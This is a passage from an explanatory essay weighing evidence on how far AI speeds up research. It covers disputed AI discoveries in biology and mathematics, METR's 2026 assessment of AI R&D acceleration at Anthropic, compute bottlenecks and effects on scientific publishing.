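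Both accounts could be true. Even if the Copenhagen group found the system first, it could be new to the published literature, and Claude could have contributed something. Scientists usually give priority to whoever publishes first, so a literature search is the standard test of novelty, but it can't find four years of unpublished work. An AI model adds a further complication, because the unpublished work may have reached it through its users.

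On the group's account, people chose the problem and produced at least some of the evidence. Finding out what Claude added would require comparing dated laboratory notes with the full record of the conversations. If the group described the system before Claude did, Claude may have helped to interpret it but didn't discover it. A stronger test would be to give Claude the same task several times without the group's findings. If it kept proposing the same system, its contribution would be substantial whatever the group had known. The test works only if Claude didn't learn the findings during training. An outside laboratory could confirm that the enzymes do what Anthropic says, but that wouldn't show who found them.

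The dispute over Navier–Stokes raises the same difficulty. Alpöge and Buckmaster had worked on related problems using several AI models, including OpenAI's, and Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have benefited from that work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. The company also points out that the proofs differ considerably. This is decent evidence against copying, though a model could pick up a promising idea without reproducing the proof. Lean can't show where the idea came from in either case, because it only checks whether a statement follows.

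### Why mathematics moved first

Mathematicians need no laboratory, and a program can check a finished proof, so thousands of agents can try ideas at the same time. As in coding, automatic checking also makes it easier to train models by reinforcement learning. But to study an enzyme, someone has to make and test it.

This explanation can account for AlphaFold, an apparent counterexample, if it is about the supply of checked answers rather than about mathematics as such. AlphaFold transformed part of an experimental science in 2020, more than five years before a language model first solved a fairly well-known open problem in mathematics, the Erdős unit distance conjecture. But AlphaFold's predictions were also easy to check. By 2020, experimenters had spent about five decades filling a public database with some 170,000 protein structures, and a computer can compare a prediction with one of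 these almost instantly.

A biologist who looks up a new protein has to trust AlphaFold's track record and confidence score or do the experiment after all, so AlphaFold had to be reliable. A model that searches for proofs can fail most of the time and still be useful, because a mathematician can check each proof it produces.

In mathematics too, easy checking explains only part of AI's progress. Lean has existed since the mid-2010s, long before AI could prove much with it. OpenAI's agents found their Navier–Stokes argument before GPT-6 Astra translated it into Lean, and most of the main results in the 722 manuscripts still have no Lean proof. In those cases the models must have become fairly good at producing sound arguments without a formal check at every step, perhaps because they trained on so many problems with checkable answers.

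Some of mathematics' lead over other sciences may also reflect where AI companies choose to spend their money, including several million dollars of computing in one week on a single famous problem. Mathematics has a reputation for being extremely hard, and Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) suggests that impressive proofs could help OpenAI before its planned stock-market listing.

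Still, even with more money, some results would remain harder to check than others. A laboratory with robots that make and test thousands of enzyme variants can score candidates automatically, as AlphaEvolve does, though the process is slower and more expensive. Measuring a drug's effects over ten years requires following patients who take it for ten years.

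## How much does AI speed up research as a whole?

Research has other slow stages besides drug trials. Researchers have to choose a question, run experiments and write up the results, and then other people review the work and try to repeat it. If AI speeds up only some of these stages, researchers can produce many more results while their field advances only a little faster.

*Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, a report by the trade association BIO (2021), found that successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years from the first trial in people to approval. Suppose finding the molecule and testing it in the laboratory takes four years before that. If AI halves those four years, the drug arrives after 12.5 years instead of 14.5. Even if AI made the laboratory stage instant, the drug would still take 10.5 years.

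Choosing better molecules could matter more than finding them faster. According to BIO, regulators eventually approved only 7.9% of the drugs that entered human trials. If AI doubled that share, the same trials would produce twice as many medicines. Early evidence on whether AI chooses better molecules is mixed. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules passed the first phase, which mainly tests safety. That is better than usual, but only about 40% passed the second phase, which tests whether the drug works, and this is close to the historical average. Very few of the molecules had reached the second phase, so the 40% figure could easily change.

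Replication can limit progress in a similar way. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 results a year, 60% of them are true, and other laboratories have time to repeat 100. They confirm about 60. If AI doubles the number of results and nothing else changes, they still confirm about 60. If the share of true results also drops to 50%, they confirm only about 50.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

AI research is a good place to look for a large speed-up because its experiments are computer programs, which don't require waiting for patients. The most thorough measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, examining training compute, staffing, benchmark scores for unreleased models and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic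 Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team had about two and a half full-time staff and that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

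The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures progress on benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5–2.8).

The estimate depends a lot on which models METR includes and how it analyses them:

| Way of measuring | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, without the newest internal models | 1.7× |
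| Anthropic's index, with them | 1.9× |
| The same, across other reasonable analyses | 1.1–2.9× |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4× |

The first figure comes from Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, as Infobae reports, and the last two appear in Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic finished training its three newest internal models between July and October, according to The Indian Express. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi acknowledges that someone who looks only at public models can argue that Anthropic made one sudden jump with Claude Mythos and then continued at its old pace. Such a jump could come from a single good idea. The internal models make this explanation less likely, but outsiders can't test them.

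### Was the earlier pace unusually slow?

Anthropic's recent progress could also look fast because its earlier progress was slow. Naam argues that much of the acceleration in the public record came from Anthropic catching up with the leading developers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic used to gain 10 points a year on an index while its rivals gained 14, and that it now gains 19. It would be 1.9 times as fast as it used to be but only about 1.4 times as fast as its rivals used to be, so 1.9 and 1.4 could both be right. METR lists an unusually slow period from 2023 to 2025 as a reason it may have overestimated the acceleration.

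Another reason METR gives is that the index consists of verifiable tasks, which are the easiest to train for, so scores may rise faster than the ability to do messier work. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that agents complete 80% of the time seems to have grown much more slowly than benchmark trends suggest. But METR also saw evidence that the index has sometimes understated the growth in real-world impact, so the index could be wrong in either direction.

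For Anthropic alone, a factor between 1.4 and 2 looks more likely than either end of METR's range.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as before, it would have been about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, writes that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

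Training compute is only part of the computing power a developer uses, though. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

Here *L* is research labour, by people or AI, and *C* is the computing power available for research. Doubling labour alone makes progress 46% faster, while doubling both makes it twice as fast.

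When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so Anthropic has good reason to buy more computers for them. Tadepalli finds that allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If labour and computing power grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of their combined effect, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

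Even if Anthropic bought the extra computers because of AI, a company with the same models but without those computers would have sped up much less. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis doesn't determine AI's share, but it suggests that part of the doubling is expensive to sustain, since a company that doubles its progress by spending far more hasn't made research much easier.

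### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Users of Anthropic's strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. Their reports are weak evidence, but they don't necessarily contradict a twofold speed-up of research as a whole. Suppose that 45% of a research project's time goes into waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes everything else 12 times faster. The whole project then goes 2.0 times as fast. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the project would go only 2.2 times as fast.

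Greenblatt's formula gives a higher estimate because extra labour can partly make up for scarce computing power, for example through more careful experiment design. With twelve times the labour and the same computers, progress would be 3.9 times as fast, above METR's range. Doubling progress through labour alone would require researchers to become 3.5 times as productive.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines a similar claim. A true fourfold gain would be as useful as every technical employee doing four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considered such a gain very unlikely for the models of the time. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, wording and coarse questions.

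Counting code avoids the problem of self-reports but can overstate productivity gains. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), in a note he presents as his own opinion, calculates that coding agents must have made researchers more than twice as productive if the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones. That assumption is doubtful, because developers on GitHub wrote 17 times as many lines but released only 1.3 times as much software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain.

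### Anthropic's own estimates

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speedup, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. No measurement of this kind can distinguish 1.97 from 2, but Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to whether the speedup reaches 2.

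Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the policy's threshold is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation by AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious, finding it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold while agreeing that catastrophic risks from them were low.

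Anthropic's September assessment instead estimated the share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. This share doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If people still did the other 74% at their old pace, research could go at most 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed would therefore require AI to help a lot with the work that people lead. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that the gains come mainly from assistance and that fully autonomous contributions remain limited.

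### Will the speed-up feed on itself?

Better models could speed up research, which would produce still better models. Whether this loop keeps accelerating depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Suppose each improvement makes research 20% faster, but the next one takes 10% more work. Each improvement then takes about 8% less time than the last, so if the first takes a month, the one ten rounds later takes about 13 days. If each improvement still makes research 20% faster but the next one takes 30% more work, the one ten rounds later takes more than two months.

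Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. One year of faster progress is too little to show whether the acceleration compounds. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

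### Evidence that outsiders can't check

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but without the redacted evidence readers can't tell whether the 80% is a careful estimate or little more than a guess.

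In 2024, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a paper by MIT doctoral student Aidan Toner-Rodgers, claimed that an AI tool had helped scientists at a large company discover 44% more materials and file 39% more patents. Nobody else could check the data, but leading economists praised the paper and it became a standard example of AI speeding up science. In May 2025, MIT said it had no confidence in the data or the findings, so the paper provides no evidence about AI's effects.

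METR's report is much better supported. It names the company, several people examined the company's data, and McCandlish says many of METR's conclusions match his own. But other researchers can't repeat the analysis.

### Tests outside the companies

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and authors may prefer their own approach. Even so, the failures fit METR's finding that models are much better at well-specified work than at work that needs judgement.

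Laboratory work also requires manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models from mid-2025. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

These percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, too few to show that AI made no difference. The results are roughly compatible with anything from a nine-percentage-point drop in the completion rate to a six-point rise. Newer models may also give better help. But the low rates in both groups suggest that a lack of information was not the only thing holding novices back.

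### More papers, fewer topics

Across science, the clearest effect of AI is on how much individuals publish. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao et al., 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI use was also associated with a 4.6% narrower range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists.

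Much of this work used older kinds of machine learning, so the study provides little evidence about chatbots. Productive, well-funded scientists may also be more likely to adopt AI, which would exaggerate its effect on output. The narrowing is modest, and concentrating on fewer topics could be sensible if they are the most promising. A less welcome explanation is that AI draws scientists towards questions with plentiful data, where it works best, whether or not those questions matter most.

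*Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) found that scientists who seemed to have started writing with language models went on to post between 24% and 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. The study inferred AI use from the wording of abstracts, so it will have misclassified some people. Some of the gain is surely good for science, since writing in English is slow for many researchers with good results.

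But the same study found that polished writing had become a worse guide to quality. Before language models, papers with more complex language tended to be better, but this relationship reversed among papers written with AI. Reviewers used to set aside badly written papers quickly. Now they have to examine the content of a larger share of papers, and there are also more papers to review.

Some reviewers have responded by using AI themselves. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that AI wrote about 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, though its classifier can make mistakes. AI reviews could help if they catch errors that tired people miss. But if they mostly judge a paper by how it reads, they will fail on the papers that language models have made harder to judge.
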